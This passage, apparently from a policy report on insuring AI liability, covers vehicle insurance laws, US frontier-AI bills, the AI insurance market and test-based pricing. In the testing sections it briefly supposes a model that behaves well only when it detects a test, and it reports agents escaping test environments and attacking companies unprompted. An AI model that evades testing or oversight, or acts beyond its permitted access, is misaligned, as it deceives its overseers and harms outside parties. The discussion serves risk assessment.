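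A single accident can cost more than that. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. *Fortune* later reported that she received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise could pay because General Motors backed it, but a startup with a $5 million policy and no other money would have left her at least $3 million short.

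California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within a month of the accident. A robotaxi company that can't run its cars without a driver has almost no business, so the threat of suspension probably gave Cruise a stronger reason to be careful than the insurance requirement did.

### Britain's rule that the insurer pays first

British motorists have had to carry liability insurance since 1930, but that insurance was designed for drivers who make mistakes. If software is driving, the person behind the wheel may have done nothing wrong, and a victim would have to sue the manufacturer and prove that the car was defective. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids this by making the car's insurer directly liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer must also compensate the person behind the wheel if they are injured.

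The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim. Suppose a car misreads a junction and causes £2 million of injuries. The insurer pays and sues the manufacturer. If the insurer proves a defect, the manufacturer bears the cost; otherwise the insurer has to cover it from motorists' premiums.

The victim is paid whether or not the insurer wins its claim against the manufacturer, but the manufacturer's incentive to take care depends on the outcome of that claim. An insurer is more likely to win than an injured pedestrian, because it can afford to hire engineers and may have several claims involving the same model of car. It can also charge more to insure a model with a poor record, which makes that model harder to sell.

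The Act also lets an insurer refuse to compensate an owner who altered the software against the policy's rules, or who failed to install an update that the owner should have known was critical for safety. The threat of refusal encourages owners to take care. The insurer must still pay other victims, but it can then try to recover the money from the owner.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. This company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must be of good financial standing. When Parliament passed the Act, the government had not listed any cars as self-driving under the 2018 scheme, so no claims had tested that scheme. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the new system fully into force in the second half of 2027.

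Germany also built on its existing motor insurance. Its 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires the vehicle's keeper to insure the person who supervises it remotely.

### Why cars are easier to insure than frontier models

A single car can do only limited damage. In 2001 a Land Rover left a British motorway, ended up on a railway line and caused a train crash that killed ten people. The driver's insurer faced a bill of more than £20 million, which was extraordinary for a motor claim but hundreds of times smaller than the $20 billion in Trout's test. A faulty software update could cause many crashes at once, but each car could still do damage only by hitting something.

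Insurers can also measure how much a car is used. In 2024 Di Lillo and colleagues, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo, estimated that human drivers would have caused 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver. Waymo's cars caused nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Waymo has an interest in the result, and two injury claims is a small number, but an insurer can check the comparison against its own records and repeat it as Waymo's cars drive more miles.

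Insurers can measure a self-driving car's exposure in miles, but nobody has an equivalent unit for a general-purpose model. The number of requests is a poor measure of the danger, because a request for a recipe counts the same as a request for help attacking a bank. A car's software also does one job on public roads, while a customer can connect a general-purpose model to a hospital's records or a factory's controls without telling the developer's insurer.

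Lawmakers also benefited from motor insurance already being compulsory. Insurers had claims departments, courts had long experience of valuing injuries, and the police could check whether a car was insured. Britain only had to extend existing motor cover to cars driving themselves. A legislator who required frontier developers to insure would have to decide what the policy must cover, how much cover is enough and what happens if no insurer will sell it.

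### Europe's proposal for compulsory AI insurance

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose AI liability rules that would make operators of high-risk systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. Operators would have included both the business that used the system and any company that continued to control its features and supply essential support, so some developers would have needed insurance too.

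Parliament also proposed low limits on compensation, at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. Each limit was a total shared by everyone harmed by the same operation of a system. If a system killed ten people whose families were each owed €1 million, each family would have received only €200,000. Insurers could easily have covered such sums, but strict liability would have put very little pressure on a company whose system might kill hundreds. Parliament rejected using public money to fill gaps in insurance.

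The Commission chose a weaker approach in September 2022. Its proposed AI Liability Directive kept the ordinary rule that a victim must show fault, but would have made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The proposal did not require insurance, but the Commission would have had to reconsider both insurance and strict liability several years after the rules took effect. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

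The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes harm. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects introduced after the sale by software updates under its control.

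The Directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose factories stop after a cyberattack would need another legal basis for its claim. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, which would protect volunteers who publish a model's weights for free. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may choose to use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

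The EU's AI Act requires the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems to carry liability insurance for this work, unless their government takes on the liability. It doesn't require developers to carry insurance. A certifier that carelessly approves a dangerous system may have to pay damages, so its insurer has a reason to check how the certifier works.

### Licensed verifiers in the American bills

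The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican and Democratic members introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage.

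If a licensed verifier wrongly approved a model and a catastrophe followed, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused the harm. A merely careless verifier would owe them nothing but could lose its licence. An insurer that misjudged the same model would have to pay claims, which is why Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers insurers to verifiers that developers choose and pay.

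The bill does not require developers to insure or prove they could pay damages. Its verification duty applies only to companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. These companies can do the most damage, but they are also among the most likely to be able to pay for it. A developer that breaks the verification rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation, but the penalty would not compensate victims.

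States could probably still require AI developers to carry insurance. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, and insurance is not among them. But it would also stop states from making any certification or approval a condition of releasing a model, if the rule relates to catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that compulsory insurance amounts to such a condition, since no insurer would sell a large policy without inspecting the model.

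California has already passed a law on verifiers, SB 813. An earlier version of the bill would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026, although Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. The final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating verifiers by January 2028 and leaves developers free to ignore them. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

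Connecticut's 2026 law creates a pilot programme in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Weil says their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

Illinois considered both more protection for developers and more scrutiny. One bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A careless firm that had published its reports would owe nothing for the $20 billion accident in the earlier example, so neither the threat of lawsuits nor an insurance premium would give it a reason to buy the $50 million safety measure.

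The Illinois legislature passed a different bill, SB 315. It goes beyond California's existing rules mainly by adding a yearly outside audit, according to *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that also covers other states. The audit checks whether a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has complied with the law.

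Senators were working on a federal bill of their own. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described talks on a duty of care that would require developers to aim to prevent catastrophes when designing their products. Under the bill, the government could also block certain models. In November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, described a draft that would require regular outside reviews and let a federal judge halt a model that posed an imminent danger.

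| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main requirement | Duty to insure or prove ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Largest developers hire licensed verifiers | None in the bill |
| California SB 813 | Law, in effect from January 2027 | None for developers | None in the law |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | State tests the use of verifiers | None in the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) summary of the pilot |
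| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit | None in the California committee's summary |
| Senate negotiators' bill | No text published by mid-September | Duty of care | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Regular outside reviews | None in Baker Botts' summary |

Other members of Congress wanted to make lawsuits easier. Grande (2026) reported on 30 September that senators from both parties supported holding the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when people misuse the models (*Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat published a draft to help people harmed by AI sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Such laws would increase what a careless developer owes without ensuring that it could pay.

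Tam's *United States* reports that none of the federal proposals had become law by late November. California, however, required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect in January 2027.

### The case for relying on existing liability law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Much of their argument also applies to an insurance mandate. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its models better than a regulator or an insurer does, and nobody has to measure the risk in advance.

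The argument is strongest for the richest companies, such as Anthropic, which could pay a $20 billion judgment itself. If the law required it to insure against a judgment of that size, at a premium that didn't depend on how careful it was, the mandate could make it less careful to prevent any accident costing up to that amount.

A mandate could also take effect before insurers are ready to sell enough cover, as one did for fuel tanks. Liability law avoids this problem because it can apply without an existing insurance market.

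Some people in government and industry oppose a liability shield for the same reason that Bessent and Sacks support existing law. According to Mondaq, they argue that exposure to lawsuits makes developers manage risk properly. On this view, a bill like Illinois's SB 3444 would be a serious mistake even if the government added strict safety rules.

Nobody knows how much liability developers face. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough, and that there are few precedents on how careful a developer must be. The user's instructions also shape what a model does, so a developer and its customer can each blame the other. In a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January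 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Victims of a cyberattack face a further obstacle because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A hospital whose patients die after its systems fail may have a claim, while a shop that only loses a week's sales may not. If an attack costs thousands of businesses $20 billion in lost sales, the developer could therefore owe only a small part of that sum.

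States can settle some of these questions. Since January 2026, according to California Courts, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove their case, including carelessness where the law requires it.

An insurance mandate would not remove the uncertainty about when developers are liable, because a liability insurer pays only what its policyholder owes. Suppose an insurer agrees that a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of harm, but doesn't know whether courts would hold the developer liable in 20% of such cases or 80%. Expected claims are $40 million a year at 20% and $160 million at 80%. The insurer would probably charge for the higher figure or refuse to sell the policy. Clearer liability law would therefore help insurers and victims,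 though not the victims of a developer that cannot pay.

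## The market for AI liability cover in 2026

The broker Aon, quoted in the Hindustan Times, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is in silent cover, meaning policies that neither name AI losses nor exclude them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) attributes the same figure to a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The figure can only be rough, because ordinary policies charge a single premium for AI and every other cause of loss. Aon and AIUC earn more when businesses buy extra cover, and some people in the industry regard warnings about silent cover as a campaign to sell new products.

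### Silent cover and the exclusions that remove it

Ordinary policies can cover AI losses because they pay for broad kinds of harm, whatever the cause. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI system that invents an important detail when writing up a consultation. The doctor doesn't notice, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. The doctor's malpractice insurance should pay, because this is an ordinary medical error. But if the false note triggers a prescription with no doctor involved, the insurer could argue that nobody performed the professional service it agreed to cover.

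Silent cover helps victims but does little to improve safety, because a clinic that checks every AI-written note pays the same premium as one that checks none.

Insurers now have standard wording to exclude harm from generative AI. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes policy forms for much of the American market, released three optional exclusions for use from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. The broadest, CG 40 47, stops a general liability policy from paying for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, if the harm arises out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and finished work.

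Verisk defines generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A chatbot fits that definition, but software that only spots defective parts on a production line may not. Some AI losses could therefore remain in silent cover even under the CG 40 47 exclusion. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

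Other exclusions are broader. One from the insurer W. R. Berkley, for policies that protect executives and professionals, removes cover for any claim arising out of anyone's "use, deployment, or development" of AI. But if an exclusion defines AI broadly enough to include predictive text, a policyholder can argue that the definition is ambiguous, and American courts usually read ambiguous terms in the policyholder's favour.

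### How many exclusions are in use

Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports the most detailed count of generative AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The records come from 49 states and the District of Columbia and cover several types of business insurance.

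The 4,078 records are filings, not insurers or policies. An insurer that filed one form in all 50 places could account for 50 records, so the total is equivalent to about 82 nationwide filings. "In force" means that an insurer may use the form in a given state, even if it has not yet added the form to any policy.

The count of insurers with the option to use Verisk's forms suggests that many want the power to exclude AI, but it does not measure how many customers have lost cover. AIG told the Financial Times in late 2025 that it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusions, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. In 2026 it had the option to use Verisk's forms, and a spokesman said that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, who helped to write the exclusions at Verisk, did not know in July how many insurers were using them. The broker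 Gallagher wrote in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 was beginning to appear on policies, and lawyers writing in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still called the rollout limited in November.

### Marsh's objection

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer insisted on doing so. Marsh negotiates for companies that buy insurance, so it has an incentive to resist any loss of cover.

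Studer's main argument is that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will be "impossible to unbundle it" from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If a builder uses a chatbot for one cost estimate, otherwise works as usual, and a wall later collapses, the insurer could try to refuse the claim by arguing that the estimate contributed to the collapse. The two sides would then have to argue about how much the chatbot mattered. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, says there have been very few AI claims so far.

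Lam replies that without exclusions, some insurers would refuse to cover a business at all. An exclusion lets them keep covering the risks they know how to price. This is a reasonable defence of a narrow exclusion, but a weaker defence of one that removes cover for a collapsed wall because of a single estimate. If the builder has few assets, anyone the wall injures may also go uncompensated.

### What RAND found in incidents, lawsuits and filings

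RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the harm that AI has caused with insurers' response. RAND is an American research institute that does not sell insurance. Its researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined AI incident databases, American lawsuits, state laws, and policy forms filed by admitted insurers. Admitted insurers hold a licence from each state where they sell policies, and the state oversees the policies' wording.

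Misinformation was the most common type of incident, while lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. An insurer can therefore expect different claims depending on whether it consults an incident database or a court docket. A false news story may harm many people without leading to a lawsuit, while a copyright owner has a clear legal claim and often the money to pursue it.

Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026) reports that RAND sorted insurers into three groups and found that most of the market had not declared any position on AI. The filings show which insurers exclude AI, but RAND inferred the silent group by elimination. The filings also leave out non-admitted insurers, which face fewer rules on wording and usually sell the newest kinds of cover. The results therefore describe ordinary business insurance better than the specialist AI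 market.

Incident data are also of limited use for pricing. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen studied four databases in which reported cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Eling warns against reading these figures as estimates of insured losses, because the growth partly reflects more reporting and wider use of AI. If incidents grew by 50% while the use of AI doubled, the number of incidents per use would fall by a quarter. Insurers need to know how often people use AI without an incident, which the databases do not record.

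*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that only use AI barely appear. These businesses are the main customers for the new AI policies, so their insurers have little past experience to go on.

### Policies that name AI losses

A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which expressly names AI losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) catalogues many of these products from public sources. The Hindustan Times gives Munich Re's limit, and the National Law Review describes Cowbell's policy.

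| Insurer | Who it covers | What it pays for | Highest published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Companies that guarantee their AI's performance to customers | Payments owed when the AI misses the guaranteed standard | $50 million |
| Armilla | Companies that sell or use AI | Liability for errors such as false output | $25 million |
| AIUC | Companies that sell or use AI agents | Liability for an agent's failures | $50 million |
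| Testudo | Mid-sized businesses | Liability for AI errors, including false output | None listed by Leung and colleagues |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | Small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents | The business's own losses and claims by others | None in the National Law Review |

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance guarantees since 2018. For example, a company might sell software that detects faulty parts and promise customers 98% accuracy. If a customer's factory starts making different parts and accuracy falls to 94%, the company owes the customer money, and Munich Re covers the debt. The two sides can check such a loss by counting errors, without proving carelessness or arguing about what caused an injury.

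Cowbell's policy covers a wider range of events. It could pay when an AI agent sends money to the wrong place, acts without required approval or exposes private data, and when criminals run up large bills on a company's AI account. It could also pay for claims of discrimination, copyright infringement, injury or property damage. An ordinary cyber policy might not pay for some of these losses.

Leung and colleagues also compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. AIUC appears to cover 44 of the threats, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and Munich Re 12, judging by their public statements. Three people coded each combination separately and then settled their disagreements. Leung and colleagues treat these counts as upper bounds because they relied mainly on what insurers advertise, and the contracts could cover less.

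A policy that explicitly covers AI can still have large gaps. Some policies pay only for a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. If a shop declares one version of a chatbot and the supplier replaces it in May, a claim in June may not be covered. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, which could rule out almost any large language model. Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB define AI broadly, as "any statistical model, which produces an output or takes an autonomous ...", an executive told Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*. A broad definition helps the buyer only when the policy uses it to grant cover rather than to exclude it.

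Insurers may also require precautions. Ryan Specialty's *Why AI Hallucinates and Why That's Now an Insurable Event* mentions policies under which insurers expect a business to tell customers when they are relying on AI output, and to have a qualified lawyer review its privacy notices. A business can easily show that it has done both. Neither precaution makes the AI more accurate, though customers who have been warned may be less likely to act on a mistake.

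### AIUC's standard and audits

AIUC links its insurance to an audit against its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks the client's controls, and at least once a quarter testers try to make the agent fail. AIUC can use the results to decide whether to insure the agent and at what price.

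These tests go further than the questionnaires of early cyber insurance because they examine how the agent behaves. A company might honestly report that its agent cannot issue large refunds, but a tester might still persuade it to issue one. Quarterly tests can also catch problems that an update introduces.

AIUC has a financial interest in both the standard and the insurance. If it certifies an unsafe agent, it may have to pay the claims, which gives it a reason to be strict. But it also needs customers, and it would lose some to rivals if the standard were strict. AIUC-1 is too recent to tell from claims whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others.

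### What frontier developers can buy

Most of the products above suit a business that uses or builds on an AI model. The harm usually involves that business's own customers, and the insurer can examine a particular task. A frontier developer, however, may face claims from people who never dealt with it, over tasks that its customers chose.

Software suppliers' contracts often limit what they owe a customer to about one year's fees. If a shop pays $60,000 a year for a model and loses $1 million because of an error, it may recover only $60,000 from the supplier and need its own insurance for the rest. A stranger injured by the same model never agreed to that limit, so the developer could owe that person the full damages.

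Technology errors-and-omissions insurance suits suppliers of AI better than businesses that use it, according to a Gallagher Re report described in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. A frontier developer can therefore buy ordinary cover for its customers' financial losses. Its general liability insurance matters more for injuries to strangers. If the insurer added the CG 40 47 exclusion to that policy, the developer would lose cover for nearly every injury that its main product could cause.

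Specialist cover would replace very little of this. If Anthropic could buy the highest limits in the table from Munich Re, AIUC and Armilla, it would have $125 million of cover. That is 0.6% of the $20 billion in Trout's test, and about 16 hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These insurers might also refuse to cover Anthropic, since their policies suit AI products with defined uses. Mosaic, another specialist insurer, covers some software that contains AI but declines to cover the risks of large language models.

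The biggest developers still buy some specialist policies. The Hindustan Times reports that insurers market them as a way to reassure regulators and investors, because a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and stands to lose money if it misjudged it. But a policy with a low limit offers less reassurance. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $20 billion, so it has little financial reason to study what would make a large accident worse.

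Insurance for executives might have more influence. David Sacks suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the voluntary agreement on AI controls. A chief executive who could lose personal protection might take such a report more seriously. But insurers would have to write this condition into their policies and enforce it.

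*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards, pricing and monitoring. It treats catastrophes caused by frontier models as a separate problem that needs other forms of finance.

### How an insurer can set a price from tests

An insurer with few past claims to work from can start by testing the system. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for 1 million customer conversations a year and wants cover for claims over wrong advice. The insurer runs 3,000 test conversations, chosen at random to resemble those of real customers, and finds six harmful errors. Assume also that one error in 100 leads to a claim and that the average claim costs $5,000.

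| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the error rate | 6 ÷ 3,000 | 0.2% |
| Multiply by use | 0.2% × 1 million | 2,000 errors a year |
| Estimate the number of claims | 2,000 ÷ 100 | 20 claims a year |
| Multiply by the average claim | 20 × $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Add a charge for uncertainty | Half the gap between $100,000 and a high estimate of $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Add costs, capital and profit | Assumed | $50,000 |
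| Premium | | $200,000 |

The high estimate allows for the possibility that the test found unusually few errors by chance. Six errors in 3,000 conversations are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.39%, nearly double the measured 0.2%. The insurer could reduce this part of the premium by running more tests, but they would not reduce its uncertainty about the cost of a claim, which depends on customers and courts.

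The shop now has a reason to improve its agent. If it halves the error rate, expected claims fall to $50,000. But the insurer may struggle to confirm the improvement, because an unchanged agent would produce three or fewer errors in another 3,000 conversations about 15% of the time. With 30,000 conversations, the insurer would expect about 60 errors before the improvement and 30 after it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

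The insurer also has to reprice when the shop changes how it uses the agent. If the number of conversations doubles, expected claims double, so the policy could charge per conversation. If the shop lets the agent send refunds without approval, an error may cost far more than $5,000 and the earlier tests may not cover it, so the insurer would have to retest the agent and re-estimate severity. A yearly policy without a repricing clause would repeat the problem cyber insurers had with ransomware, when the risk changed faster than the price.

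### Why clean tests reveal little about rare disasters

Suppose the 3,000 conversations had produced no errors at all. This would not show that the true rate was zero. If p is the chance of an error in one conversation, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true error rate is 0.1%, the chance that 3,000 tests produce no errors is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. An insurer that sees no errors in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. That could still mean up to about 1,000 errors in a million conversations.

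By the same calculation, an insurer needs about 3 ÷ p clean tests to support an upper bound of p. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million tests. That may be affordable if the tests are short conversations that a computer can check, but it would be far too expensive if each test took an agent several hours and an expert had to examine the result.

For catastrophes, an insurer has to show a much lower chance of failure per request. Suppose a frontier developer handles 1 billion requests a year, and the insurer wants to show that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1%. The chance per request would have to be below one in 100 billion. Showing that would take about 300 billion tests without a disaster, as many requests as the developer handles in 300 years.

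Even these figures assume that the tests are independent. If a tester writes 30 versions of each of 100 questions, and the model gets all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 3% instead of 0.1%.

The tests must also resemble real use. Polite test questions about refunds are a poor guide to how an agent will respond to customers who try to trick it, or how the same model will behave when connected to a hospital's records. A supplier's update can make old results irrelevant even if the customer changes nothing. Insurers therefore have a practical reason to cover only a declared model and purpose, but doing so leaves frontier developers with little cover because their customers keep finding new uses.

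A model might also behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Suppose an AI agent fails in 1% of real conversations but never in one it can identify as a test. An insurer that relies on 3,000 such tests will see no failures and expect at most 1,000 errors in a million conversations, when the real number would be about 10,000. More tests of the same kind would only make the insurer more confident in the wrong estimate. Records of real use would help, if the developer keeps them and shares them with the insurer.

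Testing a model with deliberate attacks can reveal dangers that random tests miss. If an expert gets past a model's safeguards in two hours, the insurer knows the weakness exists. But the expert was looking for it, so the result doesn't show how often criminals will find it or how much damage they will do. The insurer has to judge both, much as early nuclear insurers judged the chance of a reactor accident.

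### What could set a frontier developer's premium

An insurer could still observe many features of a frontier developer that plausibly affect its risk. Evidence that they predict losses is much scarcer:

| Feature | How an insurer could check it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Licences and purchase records | Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement |
| Human supervision of AI systems | Permissions and activity logs | More than twice the rate of physical harm without it, in one incident database |
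| Access to networks and tools | Attempts to escape a test environment | A few cyberattacks by developers' own agents |
| Dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Tests by outside experts | No record of insured losses to compare |
| Strength of safeguards | Deliberate attacks | No record of insured losses to compare |
| Protection of model weights | Security inspections and attempted theft | No record of insured losses to compare |

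The copyright settlement is the clearest example of a very large payment whose risk an insurer could have spotted beforehand, in this case by asking where Anthropic got its books. But insurers can't set premiums from one case, and copyright has little to do with the catastrophes that worry legislators.

Eling's figures on supervision come from incidents in the OECD's database, so they may partly reflect which incidents attract attention. Companies also choose which systems to supervise. For example, a warehouse robot may run unsupervised while a person reviews a chatbot's letters, and the robot would cause more injuries even if supervision made no difference. The figures give an insurer a reason to ask about supervision but don't justify a particular discount.

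Saini reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed recent cyberattacks in which agents escaped controlled test environments and attacked companies without instruction. These attacks are directly linked to the agents' access, so an insurer could reasonably charge a developer more if it tests powerful agents on computers connected to the internet. Insurers do not yet know how much more to charge, because there are few cases and nobody has published comparable records for all developers, including those with no incidents.

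An insurer would have to record a feature at many companies before any harm occurred, then compare their claims, to show that it predicts losses. This could work for shops and clinics that use AI, since there are thousands of them and small losses are frequent. Frontier developers are too few and change too quickly for the method to work on catastrophes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's safety reporting system, to which pilots confidentially report hazards and near misses. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they could show sooner which precautions matter, if developers reported them honestly.

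Until then, the price of a large policy will depend mostly on judgment. Suppose one underwriter puts the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim against a developer at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Expected claims are then $1 million a year by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. A safeguard that halves the risk should therefore save the developer between $500,000 and $5 million a year, but if no one can verify the improvement, the insurer has no reason to lower the premium.

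## One model failing at many customers: correlated losses

An insurer could know each customer's risk exactly and still go bankrupt if too many claims came in the same year. Artzt and deVadoss point out in *Agentic AI and the law* that premiums from many customers can pay for a few customers' claims only if the losses are largely independent. Correlated losses, which insurers also call accumulation, occur when one cause harms many policyholders at once.

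### The same expected loss at nine times the price

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies to businesses that use AI. Each policy has a 1% chance each year of a claim for its full $1 million limit. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million.

If the claims are independent, the yearly number stays close to 100. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a year's total typically falls from the average, is:

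√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $10 million

With $100 million from premiums and another $30 million of capital, the insurer could pay every claim in all but about one year in 600.

Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and that claims arise only from a fault in it, which has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Expected claims are still $100 million. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year, so it needs $9.9 billion beyond its premiums. Investors who put up that money want a return, assumed here to be 8% a year.

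| | Independent claims | One fault triggers every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $995 million |
| Capital beyond expected claims | $30 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | $2.4 million | $792 million |
| Price per policy, before other costs | $10,240 | $89,200 |

Real portfolios fall between these extremes. If σ is the standard deviation of one policy's claims (about $99,500 here), n is the number of policies and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is:

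σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

The correlation ρ is 0 when claims are independent and 1 when they always occur together. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from $10 million to $100 million. At that correlation, when one customer has a claim, the chance that any other given customer has one in the same year is about 2% instead of 1%, a difference that would be hard to spot in claims records.

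Correlation also limits what an insurer gains by growing. If claims are independent, an insurer that doubles its customers needs only about 41% more capital beyond what it expects to pay in claims, so the cost of capital per policy falls. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation stays above about $10,000 per policy no matter how many policies the insurer sells.

### What could make AI losses arrive together

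*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company. He was more worried about a fault in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once.

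RAND identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause accumulated losses across different lines of insurance. One of its researchers also contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which describes six sources of accumulation:

| Shared cause | How it reaches many policyholders | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the law | One ruling makes many businesses liable | Unexpected legal changes helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |
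| Cloud company | An outage stops AI agents at many businesses | Three companies supply about 60% of the cloud computing that agents use |
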